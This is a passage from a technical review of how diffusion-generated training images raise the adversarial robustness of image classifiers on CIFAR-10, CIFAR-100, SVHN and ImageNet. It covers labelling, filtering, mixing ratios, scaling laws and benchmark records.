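An unconditional generator produces images without labels, so Gowal and colleagues labelled theirs with a Wide-ResNet-28-10 classifier. They had trained it in the standard way on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and it was 95.68% accurate on the test set. They generated images until they had 100,000 for each of the ten classes.

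If the labeller were equally accurate on generated images, about 43,000 of the million labels would be wrong. The true number could be lower, as *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) cites earlier evidence that diffusion-generated images are easier to classify than real ones. But some generated images may not clearly belong to any class, and these have no correct label.

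A wrong label affects only the first term of the TRADES loss, which then pushes the network towards the wrong class. The second term and the attack use no label, so training on a mislabelled image still encourages the network to keep its predictions stable under attack, though those predictions may be wrong.

Gowal and colleagues measured how much label quality matters by replacing the labeller with one that was only 74.47% accurate. Robust accuracy, in percent, fell but stayed above the level without generated images:

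| Network | No generated images | Labeller 74.47% accurate | Labeller 95.68% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 54.4 | 58.2 | 60.7 |
| Wide-ResNet-70-16 | 57.1 | 59.8 | 63.6 |

With roughly a quarter of the labels wrong, the smaller network kept about 60% of its gain and the larger one about 40%. The larger network may have kept less of its gain because it has more capacity to memorise wrong labels.

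A class-conditional generator needs no separate labeller, because the class requested for each image becomes its label. The label can still be wrong, for example if an image requested as a frog looks more like a bird. Wang and colleagues compared class-conditional images with unconditional EDM images labelled by a classifier with 96.15% accuracy. With one million images, training on the class-conditional set gave 1.4 points higher clean accuracy and 0.9 points higher robust accuracy. The class-conditional images also had a slightly better FID (1.82 against 1.96), so better labels may explain only part of the improvement.

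### Filtering the images

Filtering uses a standard-trained classifier to remove generated images with low confidence scores. For their one-million set, Wang and colleagues generated 500,000 images per class, scored each with a Wide-ResNet-28-10, and kept the 100,000 highest-scoring images in each class. For unconditional images, the score is the classifier's confidence in its most likely class, which also becomes the label. This filter cannot catch images that the classifier labels wrongly with high confidence.

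A confidence filter also favours typical examples of a class over unusual ones, which probably improves the labels but reduces variety. Wang and colleagues dropped the filter for sets larger than one million images, so their small and large sets differ in how the images were selected as well as in size.

Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023) compared several filters in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*. One keeps the images with the lowest entropy, meaning those on which a classifier is most certain. Another does nearly the opposite and keeps the images with the largest loss gradient, on the theory that a classifier has most to learn from them. A variant measures the gradient of the loss under attack. Each filter chose from images made with the guidance method described below, and the robust accuracies were, in percent:

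| Images kept | 50,000 | 200,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | 53.9 | 55.8 | 56.8 |
| Largest gradient, ordinary loss | 49.5 | 55.2 | 57.1 |
| Largest gradient, loss under attack | 55.2 | 55.4 | 57.2 |

The selection method matters a great deal when the set is small but hardly at all when it is large. With 50,000 images, selecting those with the largest ordinary gradients did worst, perhaps because many of these images have wrong labels. It is less clear why selecting by the gradient under attack avoids this problem.

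### Guiding the generator towards more useful images

A researcher can steer the generator while it works, instead of generating many images and discarding some. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to make each image more useful because diffusion models are slow. The researchers estimated that generating 100 million images takes more than 99 GPU-days.

Ouyang and colleagues start with a simplified problem in which a linear classifier separates two classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points. The real clouds are centred at μ and −μ, and the generated clouds at cμ and −cμ. They proved that the number of generated points sufficient for a low error under attack falls in proportion to 1/c. Generated classes that lie further apart than the real ones can therefore be more useful than perfect copies. In a 100-dimensional simulation, 100 generated points with c = 1.5 gave 83.4% robust accuracy, compared with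 82.4% from 100 real points.

To separate the classes in images, they use a contrastive loss, which is low when an image's features resemble those of a chosen partner and differ from those of other images. One version, InfoNCE, is

$$\ell(x_a,x_p)=-\log\frac{\exp\big(f(x_a)^{\top}f(x_p)/T\big)}{\sum_{k\neq a}\exp\big(f(x_a)^{\top}f(x_k)/T\big)}$$

Here f is a pretrained network that turns an image into a list of features, x_a is the image being generated, x_p is its partner, the x_k are the other images in the batch, and T controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar images from dissimilar ones. In the basic version, the partner is the same image one denoising step earlier.

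The method, Contrastive-DP, adds the gradient of the contrastive loss, with weight w, to the noise ε_φ that the diffusion model predicts in the image x_t at step t:

$$\tilde\epsilon_t=\epsilon_\phi(x_t,t)+w\,\nabla_{x_t}\ell(x_t,x_p)$$

Removing this adjusted noise also moves the image away from the others in its batch. The diffusion model needs no retraining. For CIFAR-10, Ouyang and colleagues used 200 steps of DDIM, a faster way of sampling from a trained DDPM.

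InfoNCE ignores classes, so it pushes two images of frogs apart just as it does images of a frog and a truck. An alternative loss with hard negative mining corrects for paired images that probably share a class and gives more weight to the most similar images from other classes. In simulations with the Gaussian clouds, only a version that also used the class labels clearly separated the two classes. The other losses spread each class into a ring.

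On CIFAR-10, guidance made little difference. These are robust accuracies in percent for a Wide-ResNet-28-10, averaged over three runs:

| Sampler | 50,000 images | 200,000 images | 1 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 56.3 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| DDIM with guidance | 56.6 | 58.2 | 60.0 |
| DDPM | 56.3 | 58.3 | 59.0 |
| DDPM with guidance | 56.2 | 58.6 | 59.7 |

Guidance was slightly worse with DDPM and 50,000 images, although Ouyang and colleagues describe it as better at every data size. In the other comparisons it gained 0.1 to 0.7 points, and the standard deviation between runs was as high as 0.28. Going from 50,000 to one million images had a much larger effect than guidance did.

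Guidance can also make labels wrong. When Ouyang and colleagues started the ordinary and guided samplers from the same noise, guidance sometimes changed the image's category. This does no harm on CIFAR-10, because a separate classifier, LaNet, labels the images afterwards. With a class-conditional generator, however, the image may no longer match the requested class.

### The mixing ratio

The best share of real images depends on the quality of the generator. Gowal and colleagues showed this with a deliberately crude generator, fitting a Gaussian distribution to the images of each class and sampling from it. The resulting images were varied but extremely blurry. They raised robust accuracy when real images made up 50% to 90% of each batch, with the best result at 80%. Robust accuracy fell when less than half of the images were real.

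Good diffusion models allow a much lower share of real images. Wang and colleagues tried the full range of shares with one million EDM images and found 30% best for both clean and robust accuracy. Their term for this is an "original-to-generated ratio" of 0.3, but it means three real images out of every ten, not three for every ten generated ones. With five million generated images, a share of 20% gave 0.05 to 0.2 points more robust accuracy than 30%. Repeated runs of one of their models had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so the exact share hardly matters between 20% and 30%.

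Both groups found that training on a million diffusion images alone works better than training on the 50,000 real images alone. Adding the real images still helps, even though the generator was trained on them, because their labels are reliable and they come from the true distribution, which the generator only approximates.

### How often the network sees each image

Wang and colleagues define an epoch as 50,000 images drawn from the mixture, however many generated images are available, rather than as one pass through the whole training set. An epoch therefore takes the same amount of computation with and without generated data.

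Let E be the number of epochs, ρ the real share and M the number of generated images. The average number of times that the network sees each image is then

$$n_{\text{real}}=\frac{\rho\,E\times 50{,}000}{50{,}000}=\rho E,\qquad n_{\text{gen}}=\frac{(1-\rho)\,E\times 50{,}000}{M}$$

In the run with one million generated images, a batch size of 512, 400 epochs and a real share of 30%, each batch holds about 154 real and 358 generated images. An epoch has about 98 batches, or 15,000 real and 35,000 generated images. Over 400 epochs, this adds up to 6 million real and 14 million generated images, counting repeats, so each real image appears 120 times and each generated image 14 times.

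The largest run used 50 million generated images, a batch size of 1,024, a real share of 20% and 2,000 epochs. Each batch held about 205 real and 819 generated images. Over the whole run, counting repeats, the model trained on 20 million real and 80 million generated images. Each real image appeared 400 times, and each generated image appeared 1.6 times on average. If the program drew generated images independently at random, about a fifth of the 50 million were never used.

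| Training run | Batch size | Epochs | Real share | Views per real image | Views per generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generated images | 512 | 400 | 100% | 400 | none |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, 1 million | 512 | 400 | 30% | 120 | 14 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, 50 million | 2,048 | 1,600 | 20% | 320 | 1.3 |
| Wide-ResNet-70-16, 50 million | 1,024 | 2,000 | 20% | 400 | 1.6 |

The batch size changes the number of weight updates but not the number of views. Holding back 1,024 real images for validation raises the number of views per remaining real image by about 2%. Repeated views of an image differ because the crop, flip and attack change each time.

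In the 400-epoch run, generated images replace most of the repeated views of real ones, so the network sees each real image 120 times instead of 400. The 2,000-epoch run brings that number back to 400 and adds 80 million views of generated images, so it combines more varied data with five times as much training.

The same calculation applies to experiments on dataset size. Wang and colleagues also trained on a set of 50 million generated images for only 400 epochs with a 30% real share. That run used at most 14 million generated images, so the network saw at most 28% of the set. A small gain from the extra images in such a run is weak evidence of how much they would help in a longer one.

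### CutMix and weight averaging

Researchers can also expand a dataset by altering its images. CutMix, for example, pastes a patch of one training image onto another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each image covers. Such methods are common in standard training, but most attempts to use them alone to stop overfitting in adversarial training had failed.

According to Wang and colleagues, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues found in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) that augmentation can raise robust accuracy when combined with weight averaging. The combination helped less when the training set also included external data, perhaps because augmentation and extra images provide some of the same variety.

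The evidence on combining CutMix with generated images is mixed. According to Wang and colleagues, Gowal and colleagues had reported that the two work together. But when Wang and colleagues added CutMix to training with one million EDM images, robust accuracy fell from 63.35% to 62.81%, while clean accuracy barely changed. None of the five augmentation methods they tested beat plain cropping and flipping. They suggest that the effect depends on implementation details. They kept weight averaging but left CutMix out.

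### The ImageNet version

Generation and adversarial training both take more compute with ImageNet's larger images. Gowal and colleagues added five million DDPM images to ImageNet and kept the share of real images at 80%. They trained a ResNet-152 for 200 epochs with adversarial perturbations limited to 4/255.

Huang and colleagues made four million 256-by-256-pixel images with a newer generator, LightningDiT. It is a latent diffusion model, which removes noise from a compressed representation before a separate network turns the result into a picture. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so they had about three generated images for each real one, compared with a thousand in Wang and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 run.

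Huang and colleagues started with two pretrained networks, ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) and ConvNeXt-B (a convolutional network). The weights came from DINOv3, a family of vision models that Meta had pretrained on a large collection of web images. They then adversarially trained all the weights for 100 epochs, using TRADES with β = 10 and a perturbation limit of 4/255. The training attack used three steps instead of ten, which reduces the computation per update, but an epoch still took about 20 minutes on four H100 processors.

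Huang and colleagues also use the diffusion model for what they call diffusion representation alignment. While the classifier trains on an attacked image, a frozen diffusion model processes a slightly noisy copy of the clean image. An extra loss term trains the classifier's internal features, after they pass through a small additional network, to point in the same direction as the diffusion model's. This added about 13% to training time on ImageNet and 4% on CIFAR-10. Results with alignment combine its effect with that of the generated images, so only the runs without it are comparable to the original recipe.

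### What "no external data" means

Before 2021, the highest robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 came from models that also trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of web images. Its owners later withdrew it because it contained offensive images and derogatory category names. RobustBench distinguishes models that used such external data from those that did not, and models trained on generated images can belong to either group.

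Gowal and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 models as using no external data because both the generator and the labeller were trained only on the 50,000 original training images. The generated images are new, but all the information in them comes from the originals and the generator's design. If any other trained component (the filter, the network that guides sampling or the classifier's starting weights) was trained on outside images, the final model has indirectly used external data.

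In an experiment on the handwritten digits of MNIST, Ouyang and colleagues combined 1,000 real digits with 4,000 generated ones. They trained the generator on only those 1,000 real digits to avoid leaking information from the rest of the dataset.

A pretrained generator breaks the rule when its training data goes beyond the classifier's. TinyImageNet, for example, is a smaller dataset with 100,000 training images in 200 of ImageNet's classes. A generator trained on all of ImageNet has seen many more photographs, including others from the same 200 classes. Gowal and colleagues used such a generator for TinyImageNet, and Wang and colleagues tested both kinds with one million images each:

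| Generated images for TinyImageNet | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 21.6 |
| From EDM trained on TinyImageNet | 53.6 | 23.4 |
| From EDM trained on ImageNet | 65.2 | 31.3 |

The gain in robust accuracy was about five times as large with the ImageNet generator. The two runs also used different shares of real images (40% and 20%), but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Most of the improvement probably came from the additional photographs the generator was trained on. When the classifier's training set is ImageNet, a generator trained only on ImageNet complies with the rule because it adds no outside photographs.

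Even if the generator uses no outside data, a pretrained classifier can. Huang and colleagues, for example, start from DINOv3 weights, which carry information from images outside ImageNet. Their ViT-B/16 reached 54.9% robust accuracy with these weights and generated images, compared with 51.6% without the generated images and 48.1% when they trained the network from scratch. Comparing models that start from the same pretrained weights can still show what generated images add. The models' absolute accuracy on corrupted or newly collected pictures is harder to interpret, because the pretraining images may have included similar ones.

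## How much generated images raise adversarial scores

Since 2020, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without external data has risen from 57% to about 75% at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Generated images account for much of this rise, but the record networks also became larger and trained for longer. These causes interact, because longer training helps mainly when there are extra images. On ImageNet, generated images have raised robust accuracy by 3 to 5 points.

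### The record on CIFAR-10

In 2020, the best CIFAR-10 network without extra data had a robust accuracy of 57.14%. The same architecture, Wide-ResNet-70-16, reached 65.87% when its training set also included external photographs. Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10% with 100 million DDPM images instead of external photographs. Their network's clean accuracy was 88.74%, lower than the 91.10% of the network trained with external data. Wang and colleagues used 50 million EDM images and exceeded both of these networks in clean and robust accuracy.

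Later records relied more on the choice of network and on longer training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 73.71% with a larger Wide-ResNet and 300 million generated images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reached 74.97% with the vision transformer ViT-L/2. It used the 50 million EDM images that Wang and colleagues had released, but trained for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000. That score appears to be the highest reported that a stronger attack has not since lowered. In 2026, Huang and colleagues reached 72.03% with a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, in 2,000 epochs.

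| Work | Network | Extra images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best without extra data, 2020 | Wide-ResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| Best with external data, 2020 | Wide-ResNet-70-16 | External photographs | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | Wide-ResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Wide-ResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25 | 70.69 |
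| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | Wide-ResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | ViT-L/2 | 50 million generated | 95.76 | 74.97 |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | ViT-B/2 | 50 million generated | 95.13 | 72.03 |

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, reported a higher score of 75.28% without adding any images. They took the trained network from Bartoldson and colleagues and inserted a step that replaces any internal signal close to its average value with the average. The gradient through this step is zero wherever it flattens the signal, which deprives AutoAttack of information it needs. An attack that substitutes a usable gradient lowered the score to 73.10%, according to RobustBench, slightly below the score of the unmodified network. As of April 2026, RobustBench ranked the unmodified network first and did not list the transformer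 from Wu and colleagues.

Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared adversarially trained networks with standard ones of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adversarially trained networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images. For Wide-ResNet-70-16, Bunzel uses a reference clean accuracy of 95.34%, taken from a related standard network. The adversarially trained network fell 10.1 points below that value without generated images, but only 2.1 points below it with 50 million EDM images. However, the standard network was trained without generated images. If they would have improved it too, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by more than 2.1 points when both networks use the same data.

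### Other datasets and certified accuracy

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so each class has only 500 real images. Robust accuracies are much lower than on CIFAR-10, but generated images have raised them by a similar number of points. The best Wide-ResNet-70-16 without extra data reached 30.03%. Gowal and colleagues reached 33.49% with DDPM images, and Wang and colleagues reached 42.67% with 50 million EDM images. The best earlier network with external data had reached 36.88%.

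Wu and colleagues raised the CIFAR-100 record for adversarial accuracy to 44.07% with ViT-L/2. Their clean accuracy was 82.45%, compared with 75.22% for Wang and colleagues, so changing the network and training settings helped far more on clean images than on attacked ones. Amini and colleagues had reported 44.78%, but RobustBench lists their network at 42.25% under a stronger attack.

On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, generated images helped somewhat less. A Wide-ResNet-28-10 had a robust accuracy of 56.83% without them. Wang and colleagues reached 61.85% with one million EDM images and 64.01% with 50 million.

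Certified defences prove that no change within the limit alters the prediction, so their scores don't depend on attacks. Altstidl and colleagues found in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) that generated images improve these defences too. But Huang and colleagues note that certified networks often do worse under actual attacks than adversarially trained ones, especially if the adversarial training used diffusion images.

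### Separating the causes

The rise from 57.14% to 70.69% on CIFAR-10 used the same architecture, Wide-ResNet-70-16, so network size does not explain it. Intermediate results allow a rough breakdown. Gowal and colleagues reached 63.6% with one million DDPM images, a gain of 6.5 points. Wang and colleagues reached 65.54% with one million EDM images, about 2 points more. They gained the last 5 points by increasing the number of images from one million to 50 million, the epochs from 400 to 2,000 and the batch size from 512 to 1,024.

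This breakdown is only approximate because it combines results from different papers, and its last step changes several things at once. Some other comparisons isolate a single factor:

| Factor | Comparison | Robust accuracy (%) | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding generated images | ViT-B/2, none or 90% of each batch | 56.9 → 73.8 (40-step PGD) | Nothing |
| Number of images | Wide-ResNet-28-10, 50,000 or 1 million DDPM images | 56.3 → 59.0 | Nothing reported |
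| Network size | Wide-ResNet-28-10 or 70-16, 1 million EDM images | 63.35 → 65.54 | Nothing |
| Network size | ViT-B/2 or ViT-L/2, 2,000 epochs | 71.31 → 72.17 | Nothing |
| Training length | ViT-B/2, 2,000 or 6,000 epochs | 71.31 → 72.52 | Nothing |
| Training length | ViT-L/2, 2,000 or 10,000 epochs | 72.17 → 74.97 | Nothing reported |
| Generator | Wide-ResNet-28-10, 1 million DDPM or EDM images | 60.73 → 63.96 | Labels, CutMix |
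| Number of images | Wide-ResNet-70-16, 1 million or 50 million EDM images | 65.54 → 70.69 | Epochs, batch size, real share, filtering |

The first row comes from an experiment in which Wu and colleagues varied only the share of generated images in each batch. They trained every network for 1,000 epochs:

| Generated share of each batch | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
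| Clean accuracy (%) | 77.2 | 88.9 | 91.3 | 93.3 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Accuracy under 40-step PGD (%) | 56.9 | 62.6 | 66.7 | 71.3 | 73.5 | 73.8 | 73.6 |

Even a 10% share of generated images raised adversarial scores substantially, and removing the real images altogether lowered the scores very little. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained one network entirely on generated images. It reached 71.7% under AutoAttack, one percentage point more than Wang and colleagues got with a mix of real and generated images.

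The 17-point gain probably overstates the benefit, however. When adversarial training uses a small dataset, accuracy on attacked test images falls after a certain point even though the training loss keeps improving, a problem called robust overfitting. Wu and colleagues tested the final version of each network instead of the best earlier one, which puts the network trained without generated images at a disadvantage. Gowal and colleagues, who kept the best version, found gains of only about 6 points from one million DDPM images.

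The gains from longer training in the table are partly due to the generated images, so the two effects are hard to separate. Wang and colleagues found that EDM images eliminate robust overfitting, which lets a network keep improving for thousands of epochs. Without extra images, most of that training would probably be wasted.

### Number of images or length of training?

Once a training set has tens of millions of images, the number of different images seems to matter less than the length of training. Wang and colleagues trained one Wide-ResNet-28-10 on 50 million images for 1,600 epochs, which scored 67.17%, and another on 20 million for 2,400 epochs, which scored 67.31%. The difference is about as large as the usual spread between repeated runs.

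The record networks fit this pattern. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-L/2 for 10,000 epochs of 50,000 images, which makes 500 million samples, counting repeats. They drew 80% of these samples from a set of 50 million generated images, so the network trained on each one about eight times. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained their best network on 500 million samples, but drew them from 300 million different generated images plus the real ones. Its robust accuracy was 1.3 points lower than that of ViT-L/2, despite the six times larger set of generated images. The two networks have different architectures, so this does not show that extra images are useless, but the smaller set was enough to reach the higher score.

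With small sets, the number of images matters more: Ouyang and colleagues gained about 3 points by going from 50,000 to one million.

The architecture matters too. With 50 million EDM images and 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 reached 71.31%, compared with 70.69% for Wide-ResNet-70-16, which has about three times as many weights. Wu and colleagues also changed the optimiser, the label smoothing and the TRADES weight β. The new optimiser alone does not explain the result, because it raised a Wide-ResNet-28-10 only from 67.31% to 67.42%.

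Lowering β from 5 to 2 also raised the clean accuracy of Wu and colleagues' ViT-B/2 transformer from 93.39% to 95.21%. Its robust accuracy rose slightly, from 70.98% to 71.22%, whereas the same change had lowered the robust accuracy of Wang and colleagues' Wide-ResNet by a percentage point.

### Image quality and type of generator

Even very poor images can help a little. Gowal and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of a Wide-ResNet-28-10 by 0.93 points with blurry Gaussian samples, compared with about 6 points with DDPM images. They also considered three other kinds of generator, including the generative adversarial networks StyleGAN2 and BigGAN, and found that DDPM images covered the real distribution most closely, as measured with Inception features.

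Replacing DDPM with EDM raised robust accuracy by a further 3.2 points and clean accuracy by 4.1 points for a Wide-ResNet-28-10 trained with one million images for 800 epochs. Image quality may not explain the whole gain, because the class-conditional EDM images probably also had better labels. Class-conditional EDM images had a 0.9-point advantage over unconditional ones, so labels may account for about a quarter of the 3.2 points.

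Bartoldson and colleagues isolated the effect of image quality better by running the same EDM model with five to 20 sampling steps, which produced image sets with very different FIDs. They also used two newer generators, PFGM++ (FID 1.76) and a diffusion model guided by an extra network (FID 1.65). For any given amount of computation, training on better images led to a lower loss under attack. Generators with similar FIDs gave similar results, which suggests that the type of generator matters little when image quality is the same.

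Huang and colleagues suggest that image quality, which FID measures, might not be the main reason generated images help, and point to evidence that diffusion-generated images are easier to classify than real ones. A better generator could both lower FID and make classes easier to recognise, and varying the number of sampling steps does not separate the two effects.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

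Bartoldson and colleagues used these image sets to predict how far adversarial training could go with more computation. They trained eight Wide-ResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million images. They then fitted a formula for the test loss L under attack, which can be written as

$$L(N,D,F)=\frac{A}{N^{p}}+\frac{B\,(1+F)^{r}}{D^{q}}+E\,(1+F)^{s}$$

Here N is the number of weights in the network, D the number of training images and F their FID. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third is a floor that remains however large both become. FID appears in the second and third terms, so poor images slow the gains from adding more images and raise the floor.

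Bartoldson and colleagues first fitted the formula to 40 runs on their best images, then added three sets of images of different quality to find r and s. The formula accurately predicted the losses on two sets they had left out of the fitting. It fitted poorly when they included the worst images (FID 35.54), so they also tried a more complicated formula, which led to similar conclusions.

The fitted floor on the TRADES loss is 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for perfect images with an FID of zero. Even very good generated images therefore seem to keep the loss higher than perfect images would. The TRADES loss combines errors on clean and attacked images, so it does not translate directly into robust accuracy.

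The formula can also be used to divide a computing budget between network size and number of training images, since the computation needed for training is proportional to N × D. For high-quality images, the two should grow at roughly the same rate. With ten times as much computation, the best network is about 3.0 times as large and is trained on 3.3 times as many images. For the worst images, another of the paper's fits gives a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as many images, because adding more poor images helps little.

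According to this analysis, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with a Wide-ResNet-82-8, which has 79 million weights instead of 267 million. With the same amount of training computation, it reached 71.59%, an improvement of 0.9 points. Reaching 73.71% took more computation as well as more efficient use of it.

Most of the runs behind the formula used each generated image only once. A larger D therefore means both more variety and longer training, and the formula cannot separate their effects. Its constants also apply only to Wide-ResNets. The formula doesn't cover the later result from Wu and colleagues, which came from a transformer trained repeatedly on the same images.

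When Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated the curve, robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, a billion times the roughly 10²¹ in their largest run. An extrapolation that long gives only a rough idea of the limit, but it suggests that today's methods would need an impractical amount of computation to reach it.

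Other research has also found diminishing returns with real images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 mostly standard-trained models and found that ten times as much data lowered attack success rates by only about 3 points, though their attacks had no size limit and did not use gradients.

### Attacked images that also fool people

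A robust accuracy of 100% may be impossible because some attacked images no longer match their labels. When Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their best network, the attack caused errors on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team then tried to classify both the attacked and original versions of those images. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%.

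Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the correct label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had apparently changed the image into a recognisable picture of something else. In the rest, the object had become too unclear to identify.

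In this study, about 7% of the test images no longer matched their original labels after perturbations within the 8/255 limit, which is supposed to leave the true label unchanged. Excluding these images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. This matters for small differences near the top of the ranking, because a network is not obviously better if it keeps the original label on an image that now looks like another class.

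Average human accuracy was 90.46% over all 10,000 images, close to the predicted plateau. This figure assumes that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right, so it is probably a little high. The changes to the images also weren't designed to fool these raters, and an attack tailored to human vision might fool them more often. The closeness to the plateau is suggestive, but three raters from the research team are too few to establish a human limit.

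The problem may also grow as networks improve. If a network relies on the same features as people, an attack has to alter those features to fool it. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that images made by attacking robust networks mislead people more easily than images made by attacking ordinary ones.

### Using the diffusion model's internal features

Diffusion models can also help adversarial training without generating more images. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, aligning the classifier's internal features with those of a diffusion model improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with or without generated images:

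| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy, without → with alignment (%) | Robust accuracy, without → with alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-34-10 | None | 200 | 84.62 → 89.18 | 55.27 → 57.71 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12 → 92.32 | 63.35 → 64.09 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44 → 93.17 | 67.31 → 67.86 |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 500 | 92.21 → 93.26 | 66.41 → 67.68 |
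| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 94.35 → 95.13 | 71.31 → 72.03 |

Alignment helped mostly with clean accuracy, and it helped less when training included generated images, perhaps because both methods pass on some of the same information from the diffusion model. It still helped, so training on the images alone does not extract everything useful from that model.

Two controls help show where the gain from alignment comes from. Huang and colleagues first replaced the diffusion model's features with those of a classifier trained on noisy images, which used the same network design as part of the diffusion model. With one million generated images, aligning to the classifier's features gave a robust accuracy of 62.62%, compared with 63.35% without alignment. Aligning to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image generator that they had not adapted to CIFAR-10, gave 63.60%. Features learned by generating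 images therefore seem more useful for alignment than features learned by classifying noisy ones, and a generator fitted to the target dataset works best.

### ImageNet

Huang and colleagues also trained ImageNet networks with and without four million generated images, starting from the same pretrained weights. They trained the networks only against ℓ∞ attacks of up to 4/255, so the ℓ2 attack, with a limit of 2.0, measures robustness to a type of attack not used in training. The scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

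| Network and alignment | Generated images | Clean | ℓ∞, 2/255 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | No | 71.91 | 61.31 | 49.40 | 40.01 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Yes | 74.40 | 65.26 | 54.34 | 43.54 |
| ConvNeXt-B, aligned | No | 74.53 | 64.17 | 51.77 | 44.65 |
| ConvNeXt-B, aligned | Yes | 76.30 | 67.48 | 56.42 | 47.64 |
| ViT-B/16 | No | 73.75 | 63.22 | 51.62 | 53.26 |
| ViT-B/16 | Yes | 74.67 | 65.65 | 54.88 | 50.75 |
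| ViT-B/16, aligned | No | 76.23 | 65.64 | 52.95 | 55.41 |
| ViT-B/16, aligned | Yes | 76.86 | 67.44 | 55.53 | 55.81 |

At the 4/255 limit on ImageNet, generated images added 4.9 points to ConvNeXt-B and 3.3 points to ViT-B/16. These gains are smaller than on CIFAR-10, but ImageNet has far more real images, and the networks started from pretrained weights. The resulting scores are not the highest on ImageNet. Amini and colleagues report 59.56% for the leading network in 2024, before they modified it.

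Clean accuracy rose less than robust accuracy in every comparison. For ViT-B/16, generated images raised clean accuracy by only 0.9 points. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, they have usually raised both clean and robust accuracy by several points.

The ℓ2 results are less consistent. Generated images raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered ViT-B/16's from 53.26% to 50.75%. The standard deviation between ViT-B/16 runs was 1.03 points with generated images and 0.23 without, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. With alignment, generated images made little difference to ViT-B/16's accuracy under the ℓ2 attack.

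A milder example comes from CIFAR-10, although the two networks compared differ in size as well as in training. Huang and colleagues tested two of Wang and colleagues' networks, both trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The larger network, trained with 50 million generated images, was 3.4 points more accurate under the ℓ∞ attack than the smaller one, trained with 20 million. Under an ℓ2 attack with a limit of 0.5, the larger network was slightly less accurate (69.78% compared with 70.25%). More robustness to the attack used in training does not always mean more robustness to a different one, even when both attacks make only small changes to the image.

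## Why generated images help, and what that predicts for corrupted images

A classifier adversarially trained on a small dataset, such as 50,000 images, partly memorises those images and resists attacks on them far better than attacks on new ones. Adding millions of generated images makes memorising harder, even when the generator was fitted to the same 50,000 images. This explains the higher accuracy on clean and attacked images, but it gives no particular reason to expect better accuracy on images with fog or low contrast.

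### Robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a problem simple enough to solve mathematically. Two classes form Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, one centred at μ and the other at −μ. The coordinates of μ have a typical size of 1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of up to about d^(1/4), so the clouds overlap heavily in any one coordinate. Without an attacker, a single labelled example is enough to classify new points with at most 1% error. If an attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε, the number of examples needed is roughly

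$$n \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

up to constants and a logarithmic factor. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 colour values, √d is about 55.

The square root comes from the way small errors add up. Suppose the classifier flips the sign of its negative-class examples and then averages all n examples. The average equals μ plus a random error of about σ/√n in each coordinate. A new point from the positive class gets a score of about d. Random noise in that point does little harm because its effects on the score mostly cancel. But an attacker can push every coordinate in the direction where the classifier's error lowers the score, and these effects add up to about εdσ/√n. To keep that sum below d, n must exceed ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d.

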